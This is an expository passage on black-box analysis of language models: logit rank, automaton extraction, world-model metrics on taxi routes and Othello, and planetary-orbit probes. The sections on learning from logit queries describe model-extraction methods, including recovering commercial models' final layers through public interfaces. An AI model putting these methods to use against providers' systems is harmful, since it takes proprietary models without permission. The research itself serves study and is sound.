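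The search also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. They could identify these as errors because they knew the rule behind the training data. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start.

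A small automaton may not exist, however. For the email network, L\* had reached 134 states when the experiment timed out, and that automaton's accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The method worked much better on small languages. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered exactly the language that the network had been trained on.

Language models add another difficulty because they return probabilities instead of "yes" or "no". Two texts rarely give exactly the same probabilities for every continuation, so if each distinct row counted as a state, nearly every text would have its own state. It is more useful to ask whether a few rows, added and subtracted in the right proportions, can reproduce all the others.

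### The softmax bottleneck

To predict the next token, most language models turn a text $c$ into a vector $h_c$ of $d$ numbers and store another vector $w_x$ of the same length for each token $x$. The logit of $x$ is the dot product of $h_c$ and $w_x$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

If we arrange the logits in a table with a row for each text and a column for each token, the table is the product of a matrix with $d$ columns and a matrix with $d$ rows. Its rank, the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others by scaling and adding them, is therefore at most $d$.

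An outside analyst sees log-probabilities, which differ from the logits by one constant per row. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows that changing these constants changes the rank by at most 1. So the table of log-probabilities has a rank of at most $d+1$, however many texts the analyst queries. Researchers have used this limit to recover parts of the final layers of commercial models through their public interfaces.

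Yang and colleagues studied how this limit restricts the probabilities a model can represent. At the time, $d$ was usually in the hundreds, while a vocabulary could have 100,000 tokens. They suspected that the true probabilities of language form a table of much higher rank, which no such model could reproduce, however good the rest of the network was. For example, "north" often comes before "korea" in an article on international politics but rarely does in a textbook on American history, and they doubted that a few hundred basic meanings could cover all such differences.

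Nobody has the true next-word probabilities, so their rank cannot be measured directly. "Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" instead tests a model that averages the probabilities from several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, this lowered the perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the actual next words. The improvement suggests that the limit mattered for models of that size, although averaging several predictions may have helped in other ways too.

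### A matrix of histories and futures

The softmax bottleneck concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extend the table to longer continuations. Each row of their extended logit matrix is a history, which is a text that the model has read so far. Each column pairs a future $f$, a sequence of further tokens, with a possible next token $z$. The analyst appends the future to the history, queries the model on the combined text, and records the mean-centred logit of $z$. For any text $y$ and a vocabulary $\Sigma$, this is

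$$L(z\mid y)=\log p(z\mid y)-\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{u\in\Sigma}\log p(u\mid y).$$

Subtracting the average removes the unknown constant, so an outsider with all the log-probabilities gets the same number as a developer who starts from the logits.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only the tokens "a" and "b", and the analyst tries two futures, the empty one and "a". Three histories give the following matrix:

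| History | Empty future, a | Empty future, b | Future "a", a | Future "a", b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | -1 | 2 | -2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |

The row for $h_3$ is the row for $h_1$ minus the row for $h_2$. Neither of those two rows is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2.

With the empty future, $h_1$ and $h_3$ are identical, because the model gives "a" a probability of 0.88 after both. After another "a" is added, the probability is 0.98 for $h_1$ and still 0.88 for $h_3$. The future "a" therefore distinguishes $h_1$ from $h_3$, as the extra column distinguishes rows in Angluin's table. The relation between the rows holds for logits but not for probabilities. With the empty future, "a" has a probability of 0.88 after $h_1$ and 0.50 after $h_2$, a difference of 0.38, whereas its probability after $h_3$ is 0.88.

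If the same relation held for every future, an analyst could predict all the model's outputs after $h_3$ from its outputs after $h_1$ and $h_2$. Golowich and colleagues say that a model has logit rank $d$ if every choice of histories and futures gives a matrix of rank at most $d$.

The softmax bottleneck does not imply a low logit rank. In the example, the two logits for any text are $c$ and $-c$ for some number $c$, so a table of next-token logits has a rank of at most 1. But $c$ could vary in any way with the combined text. With all 1,024 ten-token histories and all 1,024 ten-token futures, the extended matrix could have a rank of 1,024. According to the seminar slides *ReFoRM Reading Group* (Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas, 2026), transformers (the usual architecture for language models) don't have low logit rank in the worst case. So experiments are needed to find out whether trained models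 have low logit rank.

### How fast the singular values fall

Golowich and colleagues computed parts of this matrix for five open models with one to seven billion parameters. Four were transformers, and the fifth was Mamba, whose architecture updates a hidden state with each token. The largest matrices in this experiment had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, taken from Wikipedia articles. Keeping every token would have produced about ten trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each future. Using 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results.

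A real matrix of this kind almost never has exactly low rank, because small irregularities are enough to make all its rows linearly independent. We can instead measure how close it is to having low rank. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 matrices, each with a size called its singular value. Keeping the $r$ largest gives the best rank-$r$ approximation, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

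In trained models, the singular values fell roughly as a power law:

$$\sigma_i\approx C\,i^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.54 for OLMo-7b. Mehrotra and colleagues list doubled exponents for four smaller models, which correspond to $\alpha$ between 0.56 and 0.57. In contrast, the singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers are all of similar size.

An exponent of 1/2 is the threshold because the squared singular values are proportional to $i^{-2\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, their sum stays bounded as the matrix grows, so a fixed number of pieces can achieve any chosen relative accuracy. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the sum grows without limit, and the number of pieces must grow in proportion to the matrix. OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.37 before training. With that exponent, capturing half of the total squared size of a very large matrix takes roughly 6% as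 many pieces as the matrix has rows. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the number of pieces would soon become unmanageable.

But 0.54 is just above the threshold, and a fixed number of pieces can still be a very large number. If the power law held exactly for an infinite matrix, the 500 largest pieces would account for about 39% of its squared size. Reaching half would take about 8,600 pieces, and reaching 90% would take over 40 trillion. The real approximation may be considerably better, because Golowich and colleagues left the largest singular value out of the fit, and the next few don't follow the fitted line exactly.

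The conclusion about all possible texts also depends on extrapolation. Golowich and colleagues report that the exponent stays nearly the same in matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries, and they expect the power law to continue in larger ones. They also note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, perhaps because the first few singular values then have less influence on the fit. The exponent is only slightly above 1/2, so even a slow decline could eventually bring it below 1/2.

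Golowich and colleagues also compared probabilities directly, by converting each low-rank approximation back into next-token probabilities and computing their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own, which is zero only if the two are identical. This divergence also fell as a power law as the rank increased, and it was nearly the same for smaller matrices. For the untrained model, it fell but did not follow a consistent power law.

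During OLMo-1b's training, the divergence dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly to its final value. Training creates this structure, but later training makes the model somewhat harder to approximate. Nobody yet knows why, though it may be because the model picks up finer distinctions.

These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' view that language has a high rank. A matrix can be close to one of low rank and still have thousands of small components, and a slow power-law decline in component size allows for that many. The experiments also measured language models rather than language itself, and a model's next-token logits have a limited rank by design.

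Most of the combined texts were also unnatural, because the histories and futures came from separately sampled passages. A typical query might join half a sentence about an airfield to half a sentence about a singer. The histories were at most 200 characters long, so the results give little evidence about how many pieces a model would need when its predictions depend on details from many pages earlier.

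### Relations that carry over

A relation such as $h_3=h_1-h_2$ is of little interest if it holds only for the futures used to find it. To test whether such relations hold more widely, Golowich and colleagues pooled the tokens from about 5,000 futures and redistributed them at random, which produced nonsense. They then computed one low-rank approximation with the real futures and another with the scrambled ones, using the same 10,000 histories for both.

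The two approximations allow the same relations between histories exactly when their columns span the same space. Golowich and colleagues compared the spaces using principal angles, which are all zero if the spaces coincide and all 90 degrees if they are orthogonal. Many of the angles were close to zero, far more than for two random spaces of the same dimension. A relation found with nonsense futures therefore often also holds approximately for real text.

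The relations also carried over between models. Every pair of trained models shared much more of the space than expected by chance, even though one of the five was not a transformer. An untrained model shared much less with the others, but still a little more than chance. Golowich and colleagues suggest that even a transformer with random weights gives similar outputs for two texts that differ in a single token.

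Vec2vec found a similar agreement between the vectors of separately trained encoders. The same caution applies here, because all the trained models learned from large amounts of text with the same objective.

### An equivalent recurrent model

If the logit rank is exactly $d$, the model is equivalent to a very simple recurrent one. The input-switched affine network, introduced in *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016), keeps a state vector $x$ and a matrix $A_z$ for every token $z$. Without the constant terms, which one can replace with an extra coordinate that always equals 1, reading a token changes the state to

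$$x_t=A_{z_t}\,x_{t-1},$$

and the next-token probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(Bx_t)$ for a fixed matrix $B$. The softmax is the only nonlinear step, and it doesn't affect the state except through the choice of token.

Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model over fixed-length texts has an exact description of this kind with $d$ state numbers if and only if its logit matrices have rank at most $d$. In their version, the matrices in the description can depend on the position in the text as well as on the token.

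One direction has a short proof. Suppose the state after a history $h$ is $x_h$. Each token of a future multiplies the state by a matrix, and $B$ turns the result into logits. For a given future, the logits are therefore a linear function of the $d$ numbers in $x_h$, so every row of the logit matrix is a linear combination of the same $d$ rows. Mean-centring preserves this because averaging is linear. The argument fails for ordinary log-probabilities because the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is not a linear function of the state.

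For the other direction, we choose $d$ histories of each length whose rows combine linearly to give all the others. The state is the list of coefficients that express the current history's row in terms of the chosen rows. In the example, we could choose $h_1$ and $h_2$, making the state $(1,0)$ after $h_1$, $(0,1)$ after $h_2$ and $(1,-1)$ after $h_3$. The logit of "a" is the first number in the state. For a state $(x_1,x_2)$, the logit of "a" after another "a" is $2x_1+x_2$, so reading "a" must change the first number to $2x_1+x_2$. This gives 2, 1 and 1 for the three histories, as in the table. Longer futures determine the new second number.

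A finite automaton also has this form. Its state vector contains a single 1, and each symbol's matrix moves the 1 to another position. A weighted finite automaton has numbers on its transitions and returns a score for a string instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Rational Recurrences* (2018) generalizes the connection by proving that weighted finite automata can compute the state updates of a single-layer input-switched affine network. It also hypothesizes that they cannot compute the updates of LSTMs and GRUs, which are nonlinear.

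Allowing arbitrary numbers in the state can save a lot of space. Consider a model that writes 30 random binary digits and then repeats them. After the first 30, an automaton needs a separate state for every possible sequence, over a billion in all. Golowich and colleagues show that a linear state of 31 numbers can approximate this model as closely as one likes. Their construction adds one number to the state for each extra digit to remember.

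### Learning from queries and from samples

A model with a small description can still be practically impossible to learn from samples of its text, even if its logit rank is only 2. Suppose a model writes $n$ random binary digits and then one final digit. The final digit shows whether a secret selection of the earlier digits contains an odd number of 1s, but it is wrong with a fixed probability of, say, 10%. Predicting it only requires tracking whether the number of selected 1s so far is odd or even, so there are at most two different rows. Yet recovering the secret selection from samples is the noisy parity problem. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it, and some encryption schemes rely on this.

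An analyst who can query the model can solve the same problem in only $n$ steps. For each position $i$, the analyst submits a text with a 1 in that position and 0s everywhere else, and reads the probabilities for the final digit. If 1 is more likely than 0, position $i$ belongs to the secret selection. Random samples rarely isolate a single position like this, because about half of their positions contain a 1.

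Golowich and colleagues first proved a general result for models with an exactly low logit rank. Their algorithm resembles L\*. It builds a table of histories and futures, adding a new history and a new future whenever they increase the table's rank, and then fits the state updates to the resulting table. The rank cannot exceed $d$, so the algorithm eventually stops adding them. It uses random texts from the model instead of equivalence queries, so it may miss behaviour that occurs only after very rare histories.

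In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (December 2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty extended the result to models whose logit rank is only approximately low. They prove that an algorithm can learn such a model from logit queries in polynomial time, meaning that the running time and number of queries grow no faster than a fixed power of the rank, vocabulary size, text length and desired accuracy. The learned model assigns nearly the same probability as the original to any set of texts.

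An earlier theorem by Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, covers models whose probabilities, rather than logits, form a low-rank matrix. Their algorithm learns from sampled continuations of chosen texts. Sampling is not enough when the linear relations hold between logits, because differences too small to show up in samples can matter, and detecting them requires log-probabilities. For example, suppose two tokens have logits $(40,0)$ after one history and $(40,20)$ after another. The second token has a probability of about 2 in a billion at most, so samples from the two histories will look identical. But if a relation divides both rows by 40, the logits become $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.5)$, and the second token's probability is 0.27 in one case and 0.38 in the other.

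The December algorithm therefore chooses its futures as it runs. It samples new futures and tests whether its current combinations of histories predict the model's logits on them. If a prediction fails, it adds that future to its collection and starts again. In a space of $d$ dimensions, this can happen only about $d$ times for each position in the text, because each added future supplies a direction that the collection did not yet cover well. Small errors could also multiply with every token, so the algorithm solves for the combinations at all positions together and limits the size of their coefficients.

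The theorem doesn't yet apply to the models that Golowich and colleagues measured. It requires the approximation error to fall as $1/d^{C}$ for some large constant $C$. For OLMo2-1b, the average error fell only as about $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. Mehrotra and colleagues note this gap and mention parallel work that relaxes the condition.

A simplified version of the algorithm learned a rank-4,000 model of TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories. One of the learned model's stories contains the sentence "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". The sentence is recognisable English, but it shows how much the approximation loses even for a very small model.

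The number of queries is a serious obstacle for an outsider. Each pair of a history and a future needs its own query, so a matrix with 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures takes 100 million queries. Computing a mean-centred logit also requires the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, and commercial APIs that return log-probabilities often include only the few most likely tokens. Golowich and colleagues found that mean-centring made little difference in practice, but the missing tokens would still leave gaps in the matrix.

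### A predictive description without names

A low logit rank $d$ makes the description of a model compact in the sense that $d$ numbers per history are enough to predict all the continuations, without a separate list of probabilities for every possible text. The full description can still be larger than the original network. An explicit recurrent model of rank 4,000 has a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix for each token, and one of these matrices contains 16 million numbers, twice as many as TinyStories-8M has parameters.

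The description also doesn't depend on a model's architecture. An analyst can construct the same kind of matrix for a transformer and for Mamba, and can track it through training. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* draws on this linear structure to study how datasets can pass on signals that no single example shows.

But a single one of the $d$ numbers has no more meaning than an axis of an embedding, because the model's outputs determine the states only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. In the small example, we could just as well have chosen the histories $h_1$ and $h_3$, and the state after $h_2$ would then have been $(1,-1)$ instead of $(0,1)$. In contrast, a person can see that the three states of the automaton in Angluin's table stand for the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 3.

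Comparing whole rows is more informative. For each history, Golowich and colleagues looked for the other history with the most similar row. The closest match for a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was one about a Canadian air base that had become an airport, and a passage about a German submarine matched one about a German seaplane. Not every match made sense. A passage about removing price controls on airlines was closest to one about a political party with ties to the Greens. Even for the good matches, the distance between rows doesn't show whether the model's predictions are similar because of the subject, the grammar or the style.

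Golowich and colleagues leave open the problem of how to extract concepts from these vectors. Each row represents a text, so an analyst could train probes on the rows for properties chosen in advance, even if the model returns no embeddings.

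## Testing whether a sequence model has learned the rules behind its data

Nobody has fully described the process that produces ordinary text, but we can write down all the rules behind some other sequences, such as the moves in a board game or the turns a taxi makes on a street map. An analyst who has these rules can test whether the outputs of a model trained only to predict the next move or turn agree with them. Researchers often call a learned version of such rules a "world model".

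An obvious test is to check whether the model's most likely next token is always legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if, after every sequence, the tokens it predicts as possible are exactly the legal ones. However, a model can get nearly every next token right and still have learned nothing about the rules.

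Their example is cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, so the only rule is that nobody can play in a full column. The state of the game is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a model ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, it has 1,001 possible heights and is full at only one of them. No column is full in $(1000/1001)^7$, or 99.3%, of states, and in all of these every move the model predicts is legal.

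### Comparing whole continuations

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a set of rules, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be long. Suppose column 1 has room for two more discs on Connect Four board A and three more on board B, and the other columns are nearly empty on both. All seven columns are legal next moves on both boards. Playing column 1 twice is also legal on both, but playing it three times is legal only on B.

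The Myhill–Nerode boundary between B and A consists of the continuations that are legal from B but become illegal from A only at the last move. Two examples are 1, 1, 1 and 1, 4, 1, 1. To compare a model with the rules, Vafa and colleagues compute the same kind of boundary from the model's outputs. Since a language model gives almost every token some probability, they count a continuation as accepted if every token in it has a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0.01.

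Take two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$. Let $D_m$ be the continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and let $B_m$ be its boundary, the members of $D_m$ that fail after $s_2$ only at the last token. Let $D_W$ and $B_W$ be the same sets according to the true rules. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D_W|}{|B_m|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|B_W\cap D_m|}{|B_W|}.$$

The compression metric uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model's boundary should be empty. The pair scores 1 if the boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The distinction metrics use sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

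Both kinds of metric are necessary. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts every continuation after every sequence, so it has a perfect compression score of 1 but a distinction recall of 0.

The boundaries are usually too large to list. To test compression, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first sequence and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. For the true boundary, they search continuations of five tokens. An outsider who has the rules can do all this with queries that return token probabilities.

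### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on three sets of routes. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks. Given unfamiliar pairs of endpoints, the models produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

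| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The location probe predicts the current intersection from the model's last layer, so it requires access to the model's internals. All three models look excellent on that test and on whether their next turns are legal. But the first two models did badly on all the new metrics, and the random-walk model treated two routes to the same state differently about half the time.

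The low recall of the shortest-path models shows that they did not learn which turns are legal, but it doesn't show that they did badly at the task they were trained on. At each corner, the shortest path usually takes one particular street. A model that predicted such routes perfectly would give the other legal streets almost no probability, and the test would count those streets as rejected.

To show what the errors look like, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of endpoints and used an algorithm to trace them through Manhattan, following real streets wherever possible. When a route made an impossible turn, the algorithm added a new street, choosing the one that let the route continue for longest. It limited new streets to half a mile and intersections to four outgoing streets. The map for the random-walk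 model contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Even with these additions, 1,987 of the 6,400 routes did not fit the map.

A model with a perfect map could also produce a messy reconstruction if it occasionally output a wrong turn. To test this, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes, corrupted as many of them as the model had got wrong, and ran the same algorithm on the result. The reconstructed map was much closer to the real one than the model's was. This rules out isolated random errors as the explanation, but not errors that become more likely in particular situations, such as late in a long ride.

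### Forcing the taxi off its route

Vafa and colleagues used detours to test whether these faults matter in practice. At each move, with some probability, they replaced the model's choice with another turn that still left a legal route to the destination. Random detours used any legal turn, and adversarial ones used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

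| Detours | Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
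| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, the model trained on shortest paths completed 66% to 69% of rides. This is worse than it looks, because routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 moves, so about 68% of rides have no detour. The completion rate is therefore about what we would expect if nearly every detour led to failure. The random-walk model did far better, presumably because its training routes wandered all over the map.

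Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two existing models of the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The championship model had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic model 97%. Good players avoid most legal moves, so championship games, like shortest paths, are poor evidence of what is legal.

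### How much depends on the threshold

The scores depend heavily on the chosen threshold of 0.01. If a legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another, the model fails the compression test even though its predictions are nearly identical. The table shows the random-walk model's scores at other thresholds, calculated from a smaller sample than the main results.

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
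|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts so much that it cannot tell most states apart, like the Connect-4 model that ignores the board. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, since none gives perfect scores. That is correct, but at 0.0001 the model is much closer to the true map than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. The conclusion is better supported for the two shortest-path models, because their distinction recall did not exceed 0.34 at any threshold.

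The compression score is also strict because a pair fails if even one of its 30 continuations is rejected. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of being rejected, half of all pairs would fail. Rejections do not seem to be spread this evenly across pairs, at least for the shortest-path model. Its score fell only from 0.14 with 10 continuations to 0.10 with 30, so most of the pairs that failed with 30 would also have failed with 10.

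### Retraining the taxi model and looking inside it

Part of the original result came from too little training. Vafa and colleagues trained on the random-walk data for one pass. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained for six, because performance was still improving after the first. With the extra training, an ordinary transformer's compression score rose from 0.50 to 0.65, and its share of valid routes with 75% random detours rose from 74% to 85%. Their own method, NextLat, also trains the model to predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token. It scored 0.71 on compression, and 95% of its routes were valid with detours.

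In the same experiment, a higher compression score did not always come with better practical reliability. JTP, another method that trains a model to look several tokens ahead, scored 0.32 on compression, half the ordinary transformer's score, but did slightly better with detours, at 87%. Improving one metric can also worsen another. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once made the model treat equivalent routes more alike but slightly reduced its distinction precision.

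Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) present the most direct challenge in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the internals of the random-walk model and found a largely accurate map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position. When they inserted an intersection and then a turn, the model's internal position moved to the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

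Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns mainly to the model losing track of the taxi's position on this map. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a few hundred dimensions. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can exceed it. The model then makes a turn that may be legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. Such rides are rare in training but common in the test that produced the strange maps, where the endpoints were typically 32 moves apart instead of 9.

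A model can fail the compression test even when its internal position is correct. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, and 94 pairs failed the test. In every pair, the model's internal position was correct at the end of both routes, so the failures began later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes the same but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Artificially strengthening the correct position after every move raised the original score from 0.52 to 0.69, but a good part of the failure remains unexplained.

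A passenger gets the same wrong directions whether the model's map is faulty or the model has lost track of its position, so the metrics are still informative about behaviour. They also ranked the models correctly. In the two shortest-path models, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% and 17% of intersections with the same accuracy. But incoherent routes do not show that the internal map is incoherent. An outsider can't see the model's internal position, but could have varied the distance to the destination using only queries and found that the score depends heavily on the length of the ride.

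### Adapting a model to new tasks

The tests so far examine a model on the task it learned. Another approach is to teach it something new from a few examples and see how it generalises. If a model trained on Othello games represents the board and then learns that one opening has the label 1, it should give the same label to a different order of moves that leads to the same board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea as the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several.

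For rules with a finite number of states, they tossed a coin for each state to give it the label 0 or 1, then built a dataset of 100 labelled sequences. They made 100 such datasets and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, which means training it further on the new examples. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that the copy trained on dataset $D$ gives to a new sequence $x$, and $\phi(x)$ the true state after $x$. The two scores are based on

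$$P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

The first score measures whether the model treats inputs that share a state alike, and the second measures whether it distinguishes between different states. Two different states receive the same random label half the time, so even an ideal model would get only about 0.5 on the second score. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

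Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so this version of the probe is not black-box analysis. The definition also covers giving a language model the examples in its prompt, which requires only queries.

One test used a walker on a line with five positions. A transformer always predicted a legal step, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer's most likely move was legal more than 99% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them.

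The models were more likely to confuse two Othello boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often misplaced discs but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The Connect-4 example would lead us to expect this, since predicting the next move requires only the information about the board that determines that move.

It is less clear how well the probe predicts usefulness. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, respected states as well as the one trained on Othello (0.71) and distinguished them better (0.84). Yet when both learned to report which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained model was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training on games had clearly taught the model something about the board that fine-tuning on random labels did not reveal. Vafa and colleagues do find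 that architectures with better probe scores tend to learn such tasks better, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

### Planets, Newton and Kepler

In the best-known application of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But when they tested how it generalised, they found that it did not follow Newtonian mechanics, in which the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine a system's future motion. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

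They also fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law, this is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for the simplest formula that fitted the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsense, such as a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

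That comparison favours the simple method. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer, which saw only positions, could hardly have worked out the mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements reveal the mass ratio, and the formula was still wrong. So missing information probably doesn't fully explain the error.

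A small version of the test used only prompts, with three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, described only as "outcomes", and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and one type of prompt, so it is weak evidence even about these three models.

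*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames the way the original experiment presented the data. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, Liu and colleagues could recover positions from the token vectors only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. Poorly represented distances make it hard for the model to compute a force that depends on distance.

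They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to make the models more robust. What the models learned depended on how many previous positions they received. When models received 100, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When models received only two, the probes could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well. The models that received 100 positions also predicted the orbits more accurately.

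A model can fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned Kepler's, which also describes these orbits correctly. Liu and colleagues probed the models' internals but did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so their result doesn't show that the short-sighted model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

### Learning the rules of a new environment

A language model can also encounter new rules while it is in use. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test whether a model can learn such rules with a procedure called WorldTest. The model first explores an unfamiliar environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it any number of times. It then faces a task in a modified version of the environment and is scored only on its actions or answers. The procedure works equally well for people because it doesn't examine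 how the rules are represented internally.

One benchmark has 43 small grid worlds, including games and simulations of things like plant growth. Each world has three tasks: filling in a hidden part of a scene, noticing when a rule changes, and reaching a target arrangement. In the 2025 experiments, people did better on all three types of task than all five reasoning models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B.

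About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human score, to represent an engaged participant. Each model had one attempt. These models are also well behind current ones, so the size of the gap between them and people is now mainly of historical interest.

The records of how the models explored are more useful. People used about 12.5% of their different actions for resets and about another 12.5% for waiting, while every model used less than 7% for the two combined. Claude 4 Sonnet never used a reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to check whether an effect is reliable. Warrier and colleagues suggest that poor experiments partly explain the models' lower scores, but they did not test this by making the models reset more often.

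### When nobody has the rules

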